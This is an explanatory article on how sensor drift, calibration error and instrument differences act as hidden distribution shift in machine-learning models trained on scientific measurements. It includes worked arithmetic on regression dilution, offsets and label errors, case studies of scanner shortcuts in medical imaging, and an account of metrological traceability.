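# Sensor Drift and Calibration Error as Hidden Distribution Shift in Scientific AI

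## Instruments, calibration and drift, and how they shift data

Sensor drift is a change over time in how a measuring instrument responds to the same conditions. For example, a new thermometer might read 20.0 °C in a room at 20 °C, then read 20.7 °C at the same temperature a few years later. Technicians check for drift by comparing the instrument with a standard whose value they know.

Instrument error now also affects machine-learning models, because researchers train them on millions of instrument readings to forecast the weather, map vegetation from orbit, identify gases, and choose the next experiment in an automated laboratory. These models receive only the numbers an instrument produces, so if the instrument changes during years of data collection, the numbers change even when the quantity being measured does not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on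 and the data it later receives. Instrument error produces a kind of distribution shift that is unusually easy to miss, because readings from a faulty thermometer look like ordinary temperatures.

### One thermometer, one equation

For a good many instruments, over their normal working range, one line describes the response:

reading = gain × true value + offset + noise

The gain is a factor that multiplies the true value, the offset is a constant added to it, and noise is unpredictable variation from one reading to the next. Drift is a change in gain and offset over time. Suppose the thermometer left the factory with a gain of 1.00 and an offset of 0, and three years later has a gain of 1.02 and an offset of 0.3 °C. At 20 °C it now reads 1.02 × 20 + 0.3 = 20.7 °C. The error is 0.3 °C at 0 °C and 0.9 °C at 30 °C, so subtracting a single number from every reading cannot correct the record.

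The true value in the equation is the value of the measurand, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured" in the entry *measurand* of its vocabulary, the standard one in the field. The entry adds that specifying a measurand requires a description of the object and its state. A measurand is therefore something like the temperature of the air two metres above short grass, in shade, at a given place and minute, rather than just "temperature". A data set that puts such readings in the same column as rooftop readings mixes two measurands, even if every instrument is perfect.

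The JCGM defines calibration as two steps. The technician first compares the instrument's readings with standards, tracking the uncertainty in both, and then uses the comparison to work out how to convert a reading into a result. For the thermometer, baths at 0 °C and 30 °C are enough to find the gain and offset. Readings of 0.3 and 30.9 give a gain of (30.9 − 0.3) / 30 = 1.02 and an offset of 0.3 °C. With only the 30 °C bath, the technician would see an error of 0.9 °C but could not tell whether it came from an offset of 0.9 °C or a gain of 1.03.

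Adjustment means changing an instrument so that it reads correctly, for example by turning a screw or loading new constants. The JCGM treats it as separate from calibration in its entry *adjustment of a measuring system*, which also notes that the instrument usually needs to be recalibrated afterwards. People often confuse the two in everyday speech, but the difference matters to anyone assembling a data set, because an adjustment puts a jump in the readings, while calibration alone leaves them unchanged.

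The JCGM defines random error as error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to about 0.02 °C, but the 0.7 °C that the aged thermometer adds at 20 °C remains. Collecting more training data from the same instrument therefore does not remove its systematic error.

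The JCGM's official vocabulary defines drift more narrowly than most of the literature does. Its entry for *instrumental drift* excludes any change caused by a recognised influence quantity, meaning a condition such as humidity that affects the reading but is not what is being measured. *Correction Model for Metal Oxide Sensor Drift* (Abdullah, Kamarudin and colleagues, 2022) examines how gas sensors respond to ambient temperature and humidity, which is not drift by that definition. The wider usage can be defended because, if nobody logged the humidity, the person cleaning the data sees only that the same gas now gives a different reading. Below, drift means any change over time in the response to the same true value.

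### Why instruments change

Most of the causes of drift can occur in a single gas sensor. A metal-oxide sensor is a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts at its surface. With use, the film's grains can grow, and oxygen on the surface diffuses slowly into the crystal. The review *Metal oxide semiconducting nanomaterials for air quality gas sensors* treats that diffusion as the primary cause of drift, and distinguishes short-term drift in the first days of operation from drift that lasts for the sensor's whole life. Manufacturers generally remove the early drift by ageing the device artificially, according to *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, so users mostly see the slow drift, over months or longer.

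Contamination is a separate cause of drift. Some gases leave reaction products that stay on the sensor's surface and block it. This poisoning is usually slow and, according to *Self-Test Procedures for Gas Sensors Embedded in Microreactor Systems*, does not fundamentally stop the sensor from detecting gas. The owner may not notice the problem because the sensor still responds, though less strongly.

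*High-Temperature Hydrogen Sensors Based on Gallium Oxide Heterojunction Diodes* (2026) reports a device whose sensitivity, or gain, fell from above 30 µA/cm² per part per million (ppm) of hydrogen to about 10. If the response is proportional, 10 ppm of hydrogen would have produced a signal of about 300 µA/cm² at first and 100 later, and a model trained on the early relation would report the later concentration as about 3.3 ppm. A platinum device in the same tests improved with time, and its series resistance dropped from 2.6 to 0.28 Ω cm². A correction that assumed every sensor decays would have shifted its readings in the wrong direction.

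Radiation damages the cells of particle detectors. An instrument's gain can also change suddenly when staff replace a probe, a lamp or a length of cable, or install new processing software.

In *Bias corrections and prediction intervals for time-series measurements*, Hodson and Schwarz (2026) of the US Geological Survey write the total error of a sensor left outdoors as the sum of fouling, calibration drift and noise. Fouling is any physical, chemical or biological buildup on the sensor that biases its readings, and calibration drift is the bias that remains once the sensor is clean.

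Separating fouling from calibration drift is useful because routine maintenance can measure each one. The operator reads the sensor before and after cleaning it, and the difference is the fouling error plus any change in conditions during the cleaning. A second sensor alongside measures that change so it can be subtracted. If the first sensor goes from 10.6 to 10.2 while the second goes from 10.1 to 10.0, the fouling error was 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The operator then puts the clean sensor in a standard with a value of 10.0. If it reads 10.15, the calibration drift is 0.15. The checks are noisy too, and because the fouling estimate combines four readings, its variance with identical sensors is four times that of one reading. Hodson and Schwarz also consider only checks against a single reference value, which cannot separate gain from offset, as in the earlier example of the thermometer in one warm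 bath.

### Slow drift, steps and standing differences

Maintenance also shifts the data. In Hodson and Schwarz's model, cleaning resets the fouling error to zero. Recalibration, which in their usage includes the adjustment, subtracts the drift found by the check but leaves the check's own error in the instrument. If a thermometer's readings drift upward by 0.1 °C a year and it is adjusted every five years, its record climbs by 0.5 °C, drops by about 0.5 °C in one afternoon, and starts climbing again. Someone without the maintenance log could mistake the drop for a lasting fall in temperature.

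In a third pattern, instruments differ from each other but do not change. Two thermometers can differ by 0.3 °C throughout their working lives, and neither record looks odd alone. The difference appears when someone merges the records, and if one thermometer is in the north and the other in the south, it looks like a difference in climate. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes both fixed differences and gradual drift in calorimeters, detectors that measure a particle's energy by absorbing it. The cells of a calorimeter differ from the start because of manufacturing tolerances and electronics, and they differ more as radiation wears them. The paper models the ageing as one factor per cell, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the true energy, which is the gain-and-offset equation without the offset.

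Independent differences of this sort partly cancel across a large network, but differences with a common origin do not. If an operator uses one batch of standard solution for every check, the batch's error carries over to every sensor adjusted with it. Hodson and Schwarz show that the errors of successive checks against that batch are then correlated.

### From a changed instrument to shifted data

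Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give one of the clearest accounts of how this becomes a machine-learning problem. They add a third variable, Z, to the usual image X and label Y. Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. If a hospital starts to see older patients, the distribution of Z changes, which they call population shift. If it buys a different scanner, the same anatomy produces a different image, so the distribution of X given Z changes, which they call acquisition shift. A well-fitted model that predicts labels from images can still work under population shift if its training data covered patients like the new ones, but that coverage doesn't protect it against acquisition shift.

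Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, gave changes in the measurement system the more general name measurement shift. Their criterion is that restoring the features the model extracted before the shift is enough to restore its performance, without learning anything new about the classes. Their examples include hospital scanners, tissue stains, and self-driving cars in unfamiliar light and weather, though in the driving example the world changes rather than the camera. From here on, measurement shift refers only to cases where the instrument or its processing changed and the world did not.

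Restoration also can't recover the precision lost when a sensor's gain falls, because undoing a gain means dividing both the signal and the noise by it. If the hydrogen sensor has noise of 5 µA/cm², that is equivalent to 0.17 ppm at a sensitivity of 30 µA/cm² per ppm and 0.5 ppm at a sensitivity of 10. A perfect correction recovers the right average but leaves each reading three times as uncertain at the lower sensitivity.

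Sensor drift can be hard to distinguish from a real change in the sample. An electronic nose, an array of gas sensors with software that recognises smells, can track cooking oil as it goes rancid over weeks. The sensors also age during that time, and *Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety* warns that a change in their behaviour can be mistaken for a change in the oil.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error that results from misdiagnosing a shift. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, partly from recorded listening, which falls if people listen less or if a database fault fills in zeros. They tried to estimate the model's current F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1, without fresh labels. An estimator that assumed the users had changed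 was off by 0.01 when they had, and by 0.16 when the fault was the cause. Another that assumed the recording had changed was off by 0.05 under the fault and by 0.41 under a real change in behaviour. Assuming that nothing had changed gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12, so the wrong diagnosis did worse than no diagnosis. The faults were simulated, and a broken database join is cruder than an ageing sensor, but in both cases the shifted data alone are not enough to tell whether the measured quantity or the measurement changed.

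### Inputs, labels, or both

Instrument error can enter a training set through the inputs, as it does in the widely used collection of gas recordings that Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) take as their test case in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*. Experimenters injected one of six known gases into a chamber and recorded the signals of sixteen metal-oxide sensors, repeating this 13,910 times over 36 months. The experimenters chose the gas, so the labels are right and only the sensor signals drift.

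Calibration error can enter a dataset through the labels. Suppose a model is trained to estimate air temperature from satellite images, with target values from ground stations. If the station thermometers read 0.7 °C high, the best-fitting model's estimates will also be 0.7 °C high. Castro and colleagues make the same point about human annotators, noting that a model trained on radiologists' outlines of tumours learns to reproduce the outlining process rather than the underlying anatomy. Leest and colleagues leave label recording out of their analysis because, they argue, it affects only how performance is measured. That is reasonable for a model already in service, but not for a scientific training set, where the model learns to predict the faulty readings.

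A calibration offset can affect a model's inputs and targets at once, as when a model forecasts tomorrow's reading from today's reading of the same thermometer. A forecast that carries the offset forward unchanged then looks accurate. Shared electronics can cause a worse problem by making two channels drift together. Those channels will correlate even if the quantities they measure are unrelated, and a model can learn that correlation as if it were a physical relationship.

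### Why the usual checks miss it

A careful data engineer could miss a temperature sensor that has drifted to read 20.7 °C when the true value is 20.0 °C. The file format and units are unchanged, no values are missing, and both readings pass a range check that rejects anything outside −60 to 60 °C. The average has moved by less than an ordinary difference between two summers.

The standard way to test a machine learning model is to set aside a random fifth of the rows, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-out rows. If every label is 0.7 °C too high, the training and test labels share the same error. A model that has learned the error then gets a perfect score, while one that predicted the true temperature would be marked 0.7 °C wrong on every row. A random split also hides drift, because it puts rows from every month on both sides, and whatever the model learns about the instrument's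 condition in one month helps it predict the test rows from that month.

Schaller and colleagues report that standard cross-validation, which averages scores over repeated random splits, overestimates performance under sensor drift, and that several published methods fail when trained on early batches of gas recordings and tested on later ones. They explain that the same recordings can appear in both training and test sets, but this is imprecise, because each recording is in only one of the sets in any given round. The problem is that both sets contain recordings made with the sensors in similar states. Schaller and colleagues also consider this the only data set that fully represents real sensor drift in practice, so there is little evidence for general claims about methods. The order of collection can also distort results, as in a well-known set of gas recordings from a wind tunnel, where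 a model could use drift to identify the gas.

Splitting data by date is better than splitting at random, but it reveals only what changed between the two periods, and it doesn't separate instrument changes from seasonal and other changes. No split can reveal an error present throughout the record. Finding such an error requires a comparison with something outside the record, which may be hard to arrange. For example, nobody can bring MODIS, the imaging instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, back to a laboratory.

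### The other calibration

Machine-learning researchers also use the word calibration, but in a sense unrelated to measurement standards. A model has good confidence calibration when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Eastwood and colleagues use the word in this sense when they object that a common family of adaptation methods destroys calibration by pushing a model towards extreme confidence on every sample, including those it gets wrong. According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one of its working groups listed a terminology shared by metrologists and AI researchers among the needs it had identified after a workshop on AI in November 2025.

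A model can have excellent confidence calibration and still be badly wrong about the quantity it measures. If the labels run 0.7 °C high and a model's predictions scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, its 90% intervals, about half a degree either side, contain the recorded temperature 90% of the time, as they should, but the true temperature only about a quarter of the time. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) reports that models can pass the usual tests, including confidence calibration, and still measure differently from one another. For laboratories where software chooses the experiments, the rule in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) is to detect drift from measurements and never to infer its absence from the optimiser's confidence.

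## Working out what an instrument error does to a trained model

Held-out scores can hide an instrument error, so the harm to the model has to be calculated from the error's type and size. A model with one input and one slope is enough for most of the arithmetic, and much of the result carries over to neural networks.

Let x be the true value of the input, with variance 1, and let the target equal x, so the correct slope is 1. The model receives only a reading, which is x plus a random error of variance 0.25, so the error's standard deviation is half that of x.

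### Random error flattens the slope

The least-squares slope is the covariance of reading and target divided by the variance of the reading. An error unrelated to x adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance, so

fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

which here is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The model's mistake on any sample is 0.8 × (x + error) − x, or −0.2x + 0.8 × error. Squaring and averaging gives 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20.

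The formula does not include the number of samples, and *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) stresses that neither more data nor better labels restore the slope. Its example from astronomy shows how easily one can misjudge the ratio of spread to error. In a stellar spectrum with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the error is 1% of the brightness, but the brightness at a given wavelength differs from star to star by only about 10%. The useful spread is therefore ten times the error, not a hundred times, and the slope comes out 1% low. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it comes out 50% low. Squared and cubed terms shrink more, by about 4% and 8% when a linear term shrinks by 1%. A laboratory can estimate the factor by measuring the same samples twice, because it equals the correlation between repeat readings (*Reflection on modern methods*).

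Whether the flattened slope is a fault depends on what the model is for. Among samples that read 2.0, the true values average 1.6 (if both x and the error are normally distributed), and the model predicts 1.6. Changing the slope to 1 while using the same instrument would raise the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.25. But among samples whose true value is 2.0, the predictions also average 1.6, and Ting calls the effect a bias in this sense. This matters to a forecaster interested in floods or an astronomer interested in the oldest stars, because predictions for extreme cases are pulled towards the middle. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) criticizes some of the statistical literature for fitting a model to noisy data and then evaluating it on error-free inputs, which is an unacknowledged change to the problem.

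A more flexible model doesn't avoid this shrinkage. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy samples of a straight line. Its predictions shrank by the same factor as linear regression, about 0.9 when the spread of the true inputs was three times the input error and 0.5 when the two were equal. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made no difference. A straight line is the easiest case to compare with the formula, and there is no general formula for curved relations. Even for logistic regression the factor is only approximate, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. Ting's second paper also proposes a training method that allows for input error.

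With several inputs, the effect can shrink or take a different form. Averaging four sensors that read the same quantity with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.0625, and the slope recovers to 0.94. If the sensors share the same error, averaging them doesn't reduce it. Noise in one input can also shift weight onto a clean input that merely correlates with it. Suppose the target still equals x, and a second, perfectly measured input has a correlation of 0.8 with x but no effect of its own. The best fit puts a weight of 0.59 on the noisy reading of x and 0.33 on the irrelevant input. Including the second input lowers the error on the training data from 0.20 to 0.15, but the error rises to 0.36 in a region where the correlation is absent. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* raises the same problem in epidemiology, where random error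 in one variable can bias the estimated effect of another in either direction.

### Moving the model to a better or worse instrument

The model with slope 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.64 × the error variance of whatever instrument supplies its readings.

| Error variance of the instrument in use | Model trained at 0.25 | Model refitted to that instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
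| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

On the noisier instrument, 0.50 of the model's error is unavoidable because the readings have lost the information needed to remove it. The other 0.18 comes from using the wrong slope. If the instrument's error variance exceeds 1.5, the old model does worse than always predicting the average. On the perfect instrument, the model's error falls to 0.04, which looks like success, but the model still predicts 1.6 for a true value of 2.0, even though the readings contain no noise.

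Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same pattern in 432 simulated scenarios with logistic regression, the usual model in clinical prediction. They scored ranking with the c-statistic, the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who does not. When the second setting measured predictors less precisely, the c-statistic dropped from 0.745 to 0.655 and the predicted probabilities became far too extreme. When it measured them more precisely, the c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but confidence calibration suffered because the probabilities were much too close to the average. Performance carried over unchanged when both settings had the same error, and Luijken and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the difference between settings rather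 than from the error itself.

Neural networks can lose much more accuracy to a mismatch than the linear example suggests. *The Lift Spectrum* (2026) tested a network that outlines handwritten digits in images reconstructed from a simple light sensor. Trained on clean data, the network scored 57.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true outline at a low noise level and 36.0 at a higher one. Retraining at the higher level raised the score to 57.8, so almost none of the drop came from information lost to the noise. At two still higher noise levels, the retrained network scored 49.1 and 33.5.

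Mismatched noise is at least easy to look for. *Probabilistic redshift estimation of undetected galaxies from multi-band background light maps* (2026) has the model predict an image's background noise along with the quantity of interest. Users can measure the noise in the real image, so a disagreement between the two values is a sign that the training set does not represent the data in use.

### Offsets

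If the instrument acquires an offset of 0.5 after training, every prediction shifts by slope × offset, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the mean squared error rises by the square of that, from 0.20 to 0.36. An offset that was present during training and never changes adds no error, because the fit absorbs it into its constant term. The fit also absorbs a constant gain.

Large weights of opposite sign amplify offsets that differ between channels. A model that uses the difference between two neighbouring wavelength channels might have weights of 5 and −5. An offset of 0.1 in one channel then changes the output by 0.5, while the same offset in both leaves it unchanged. For a neural network, the slope in the formula becomes the gradient at the given input, so the same offset can be harmless for one sample and serious for another. The formula then holds only for small offsets.

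An instrument offset can shift a model's predicted probabilities while leaving its ranking of cases intact. In Luijken and colleagues' simulations, an offset of a quarter of a standard deviation between equally precise settings left the c-statistic at 0.700 but raised the predicted risks, by roughly four percentage points for a patient near 50%. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a controlled study that ran the same tissue slides through different scanners. The models' ranking performance stayed largely stable, but their confidence calibration shifted from scanner to scanner. A team that monitors only a ranking score would miss this shift, even though it can change which patients are treated at a clinic that uses a fixed probability threshold.

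### Errors in the labels

Random label error is the mildest kind. Positive and negative errors average out over the data, so the fitted slope doesn't shift, though the fit needs more samples to reach the same precision. The model learns systematic label error along with the real signal.

The test score is misleading in both cases, but in opposite directions. If the training and test labels have a random error of variance 0.25, independent of the error in the inputs, the model with a true error of 0.20 scores 0.45 and looks worse than it is. If the labels instead have a constant offset of 0.5, the model scores 0.20, but its error against the truth is 0.45. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports a version of the second case in classification. When the training and validation labels had the same systematic mistakes, models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

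A constant offset is also the easiest error for a later user to subtract. Label errors that depend on something visible in the inputs are worse. Satellite images show where the clouds are, so if badly shaded station thermometers read 0.5 °C high in sunshine, a model trained to predict their readings from those images will learn that sunshine adds half a degree more than it does. The resulting error in its temperature maps will be detailed and look physically reasonable.

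### Slow drift

Drift in an input behaves like extra noise during the training period and like a growing offset afterward. Suppose the sensor in the worked example drifts steadily upward by 1.0, one natural standard deviation, while the team collects training data. A steady drift over a range of 1.0 has a variance of 1/12, about 0.083, so the slope falls to 1 / 1.333 = 0.75 and the error on a random split is 0.25. Over the next period of the same length, the sensor drifts by another 1.0. Its readings are now on average 1.0 higher than in training, so predictions are on average 0.75 too high and the error is 0.25 + 0.75² = 0.81, more than three times the error on the random split.

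If a model's inputs include the date, or anything that rises with the date, the model can learn to subtract the drift. That works until a technician adjusts the sensor, after which the model keeps subtracting a drift that is no longer there.

When the labels drift, the model learns the drift as a trend in nature. If the thermometer that gains 0.1 °C a year supplies the labels in a stable climate, a model with a date input learns a warming trend of 0.1 °C a year. Its temperature prediction for the eighth year is 0.8 °C too high.

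Instrument errors have distorted oceanographic results even without machine learning. *A Flexible System for Automatic Quality Control of Oceanographic Data* (2015) reports that a persistent bias in expendable probes, which ships drop to record temperature against depth, led to errors of up to 50% in estimates of recent ocean warming. Uncorrected drift in the pressure sensors of Argo floats, robots that sink and rise through the ocean taking measurements, produced variability that did not exist. Depth is calculated from pressure, so a pressure error assigns each temperature and salinity reading to the wrong depth. If the water cools by 0.05 °C per metre, a depth error of 5 metres causes a temperature error of 0.25 °C and also shifts the salinity. *Incorporating Correlated Nugget Effects in Multivariate Spatial Models* (2025) cites an analysis of 482 Atlantic floats in which 15% of the data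 showed sensor drift or offset.

### When the instrument gives away the answer

The errors described so far distort a relation that the model should learn. A different problem arises when the data come from several instruments that each cover different places, times or classes. The model can then learn to identify which instrument produced a sample and use that to predict the answer.

Suppose a hospital has two scanners and sends most of its sick patients to one of them, so that 90% of the images from scanner A and 10% of those from scanner B show disease. Suppose the visible signs in an image indicate the correct diagnosis 80% of the time. A model that uses only the signs then scores 80%, and one that uses only the scanner scores 90%. A model that combines the two follows the scanner whenever they disagree. The scanner model does better on a random test split because the scanner really does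 predict disease in this hospital. In a clinic that owns only scanner A and where half the patients are sick, it labels everyone sick and scores 50%, while the model that uses the signs still scores 80%. In a clinic where 10% of the images from scanner A and 90% of those from scanner B show disease, the scanner model scores 10%.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could identify the source of almost every image, with 99.95% correct for NIH, and sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC (c-statistic) of 0.861 on the combined test set. A pneumonia model trained on both sources reached 0.931 on that combined set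 but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Recognising the hospital can raise the combined score, but it doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients there have pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which 5% of all images showed pneumonia, and varied only how those cases were divided between the two sources. With an equal division, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 on images from Indiana, the third system. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of NIH images showed pneumonia, the combined AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Knowing the source cannot help on the Indiana images, which all come from one system, so the lower AUC suggests the model had learned less about pneumonia itself because an easier clue was available. The size of that loss is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases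 and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the instrument. The hospitals differed in their patients, in how they labelled pneumonia, and in how technicians placed metal markers in the corner of the image. But Zech and colleagues also found that the network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and later learned that the two used portable machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department an image came from would have remained a clue to the diagnosis even in data from one hospital.

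Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested the most extreme form of the pairing by selecting real X-rays so that every image of an enlarged heart was taken with the beam in one direction and every normal image with the beam in the other. The model's training loss fell normally, and it scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pairing but about 40% when the pairing was broken. No real archive is this extreme, but every image was genuine and kept its original disease label, so checking individual records would have found nothing wrong.

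Models pick up the source of an image even when they aren't trained to identify it. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 cancer slides from more than 140 institutions and found that the institution could be identified with 70% accuracy from the features of a network trained on non-medical objects, and with over 86% accuracy from those of a network trained on cancer types. This does not prove that the models' predictions depend on the institution. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) offers stronger evidence from ten pathology models, whose classification errors followed images from the same medical centre rather than occurring at random.

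*Clever Materials* (2026) describes a test that transfers to most scientific data sets. Alongside the ordinary model, which predicts a material's property from its chemistry, the test uses a second model that predicts the authors, journal and year from the chemistry, and a third that predicts the property from those predictions alone. If the third model does nearly as well as the first, the first model's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned any chemistry. An auditor could replace the journal with the instrument's serial number. The date can serve the same purpose, as it did in the wind-tunnel gas recordings.

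### When drift does no harm

The offset formula gives a quick test of whether drift in an input matters. In the worked example, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations adds (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064 to an error of 0.20, an increase of about 3%, which is too small to justify a month of correction work. But the drift has to be compared with the signal the model needs to capture. A thermometer whose readings drift upward by 0.1 °C a year is good enough for forecasting tomorrow's temperature in a place where it varies by 5 °C from day to day. It is useless for detecting a warming of 0.2 °C per decade, because the drift adds 1 °C over ten years.

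Drift also does little harm if it is independent of everything the model uses. If many sensors drift in unrelated ways and the team assigns them to places and classes at random, the drift becomes random error, which flattens the slope a little but carries no information about place or class. Drift in a channel with zero weight has no effect, although a neural network rarely gives any channel a weight of exactly zero.

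The size of the change in the data is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models to find dividing cells in images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Models trained on images from one scanner had an average F1-score of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from another, and a common measure of the distance between data sets did not reflect the drop. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that a change of scanner reduced performance in eleven of fourteen cases, severely for MRI and minimally for CT. It hypothesizes that CT was less affected because its images depend less on the settings that vary between machines.

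### Does the 2026 bound give a usable number?

A formula that turned observed drift into a limit on the damage would save a lot of labelling. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, proves an inequality that looks like one. For a model that stays fixed over a period of length T,

variance of the risk over time ≤ (β²T / π²) × ∫ E‖J·v‖² dt

The risk is the expected loss at a given moment, J holds the model's slopes with respect to its inputs, v is the speed at which the inputs move, and β limits how fast the loss can change as the model's score changes. J·v is the offset rule, slope times shift, expressed per unit of time.

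The left-hand side measures how much the loss fluctuates during use, so a model that is equally bad from the first day to the last has a variance of zero and satisfies the bound. The bound is also loose. If steady drift moves the score of a yes/no classifier by a total of S, and β is 1, as it can be for the usual logarithmic loss, the inequality limits the standard deviation of the loss to S/π. With S = 2 that is 0.64, close to the 0.69 loss of a coin toss. A user would want to know how much the loss can rise, and the same proof limits that only to S, or 2 here. The theorem also needs inputs that move continuously, so it doesn't cover replacing a probe.

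The inequality also rests on the assumption that the loss changes only through the model's score. Landers tested this in a simulation where the chance of each label depended on the input, as it does for any input that helps predict the label. The bound failed in all 400 runs with models trained to be insensitive to the drift. A corrected version with an extra term held, but computing that term requires knowing how the chance of each label changes along the drift. In practice that takes fresh labels, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. A monitoring score derived from the theory, averaged over two or three time blocks, had rank correlations of only 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in risk on two real data sets, one of which had just six blocks.

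So the answer is no, at least as an estimate of damage, but the underlying idea that drift hurts only along directions where the model is steep has better support. Landers tested it on the 36-month gas recordings, training on the first two batches and testing on the last five. An ordinary network identified five gases with an average per-gas accuracy of 57.6%. Penalising its slopes along four drift directions, of a possible 128, raised accuracy to 68.0%. Penalising four random directions instead gave 57.4%, and penalising all directions equally gave 50.3%.

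Finding the directions is the hard part, and *The Matching Principle* (2026), which builds a more general theory on the same idea, gives no general method for doing so. Unlike most archives, the early batches Landers used came with known gases at known concentrations, so he could subtract the sensors' response to the gas and see what was left.

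## Tracing a measured value back to a standard

When an archive lacks known inputs like those in Landers' gas recordings, the nearest substitute is a documented path from each reading to a standard. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules and institutions for maintaining such paths.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same water bath and report 20.2 °C and 20.0 °C. If each result has a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 0.1 °C, the difference has a standard uncertainty of 0.14 °C, so a gap of 0.2 °C is unremarkable. If each has a standard uncertainty of 0.01 °C, the gap is fourteen times the standard uncertainty of the difference, and at least one laboratory has made a mistake or left something out of its uncertainty. Both conclusions assume that the thermometers' calibrations can be traced to the same unit through known steps.

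JCGM's vocabulary defines *metrological traceability* as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken series of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding uncertainty. The property belongs to the result and not to the instrument, so buying a thermometer advertised as "NIST-traceable" does not make its readings traceable. The policy of NIST, the US national metrology institute, makes other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

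### From the kelvin to a field thermometer

The kelvin's definition fixes the value of a physical constant, which can't be compared directly with a thermometer. National institutes therefore use an agreed scale, the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns temperatures to events such as the melting of pure gallium. Each calibration then transfers the scale from one thermometer to the next. The invented figures below show how the uncertainty grows with each calibration.

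| Step | Uncertainty added (°C) | Total so far (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| The national institute calibrates an accredited laboratory's reference thermometer | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The accredited laboratory calibrates the network operator's working standard | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The working standard ages and travels to the site | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| The operator compares the field sensor with the working standard | 0.100 | 0.105 |
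| The field sensor takes a reading months later | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The contributions are treated as independent, so each total is the square root of the sum of their squares so far. The last step combines 0.20 °C of noise with an allowance of 0.15 °C for any sensor drift since the check.

The uncertainty at the top of the chain hardly affects a single reading. If the national institute's uncertainty were ten times larger, the final uncertainty would still be 0.271 °C. Errors higher in the chain matter more in a training set, because it pools many sensors. Suppose 1,000 field sensors all trace back to one working standard. If the sensors' own errors are independent, they average down to about 0.009 °C across the network, but the 0.032 °C from the working standard does not shrink. That shared error is then the largest part of the error in the average, and it grows if sensors of the same make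 all drift the same way.

### Who keeps the system

National institutes such as NIST maintain measurement standards for their countries. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental body near Paris, coordinates their work and runs a public database of the calibrations they offer and the uncertainties they can achieve. An auditor can use the database to check whether a claimed uncertainty is plausible.

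The JCGM, whose definitions the earlier sections use, is a committee of eight international organisations, including BIPM, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and scientific unions for physics, chemistry and clinical chemistry. It publishes the vocabulary and a companion guide to uncertainty. In January 2026, ISO told the JCGM that 454 standards refer to the vocabulary and 747 to the guide.

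Most instruments are calibrated by commercial or public laboratories rather than by a national institute. These laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Its clause on traceability, reproduced in *Metrological Traceability*, requires a laboratory to document the chain of calibrations behind its results. An annex, reproduced in *Establishing Metrological Traceability*, starts with specifying the measurand and also calls for an uncertainty at each step in the chain. An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory is competent to do this, and an international arrangement lets one country accept another's accredited results.

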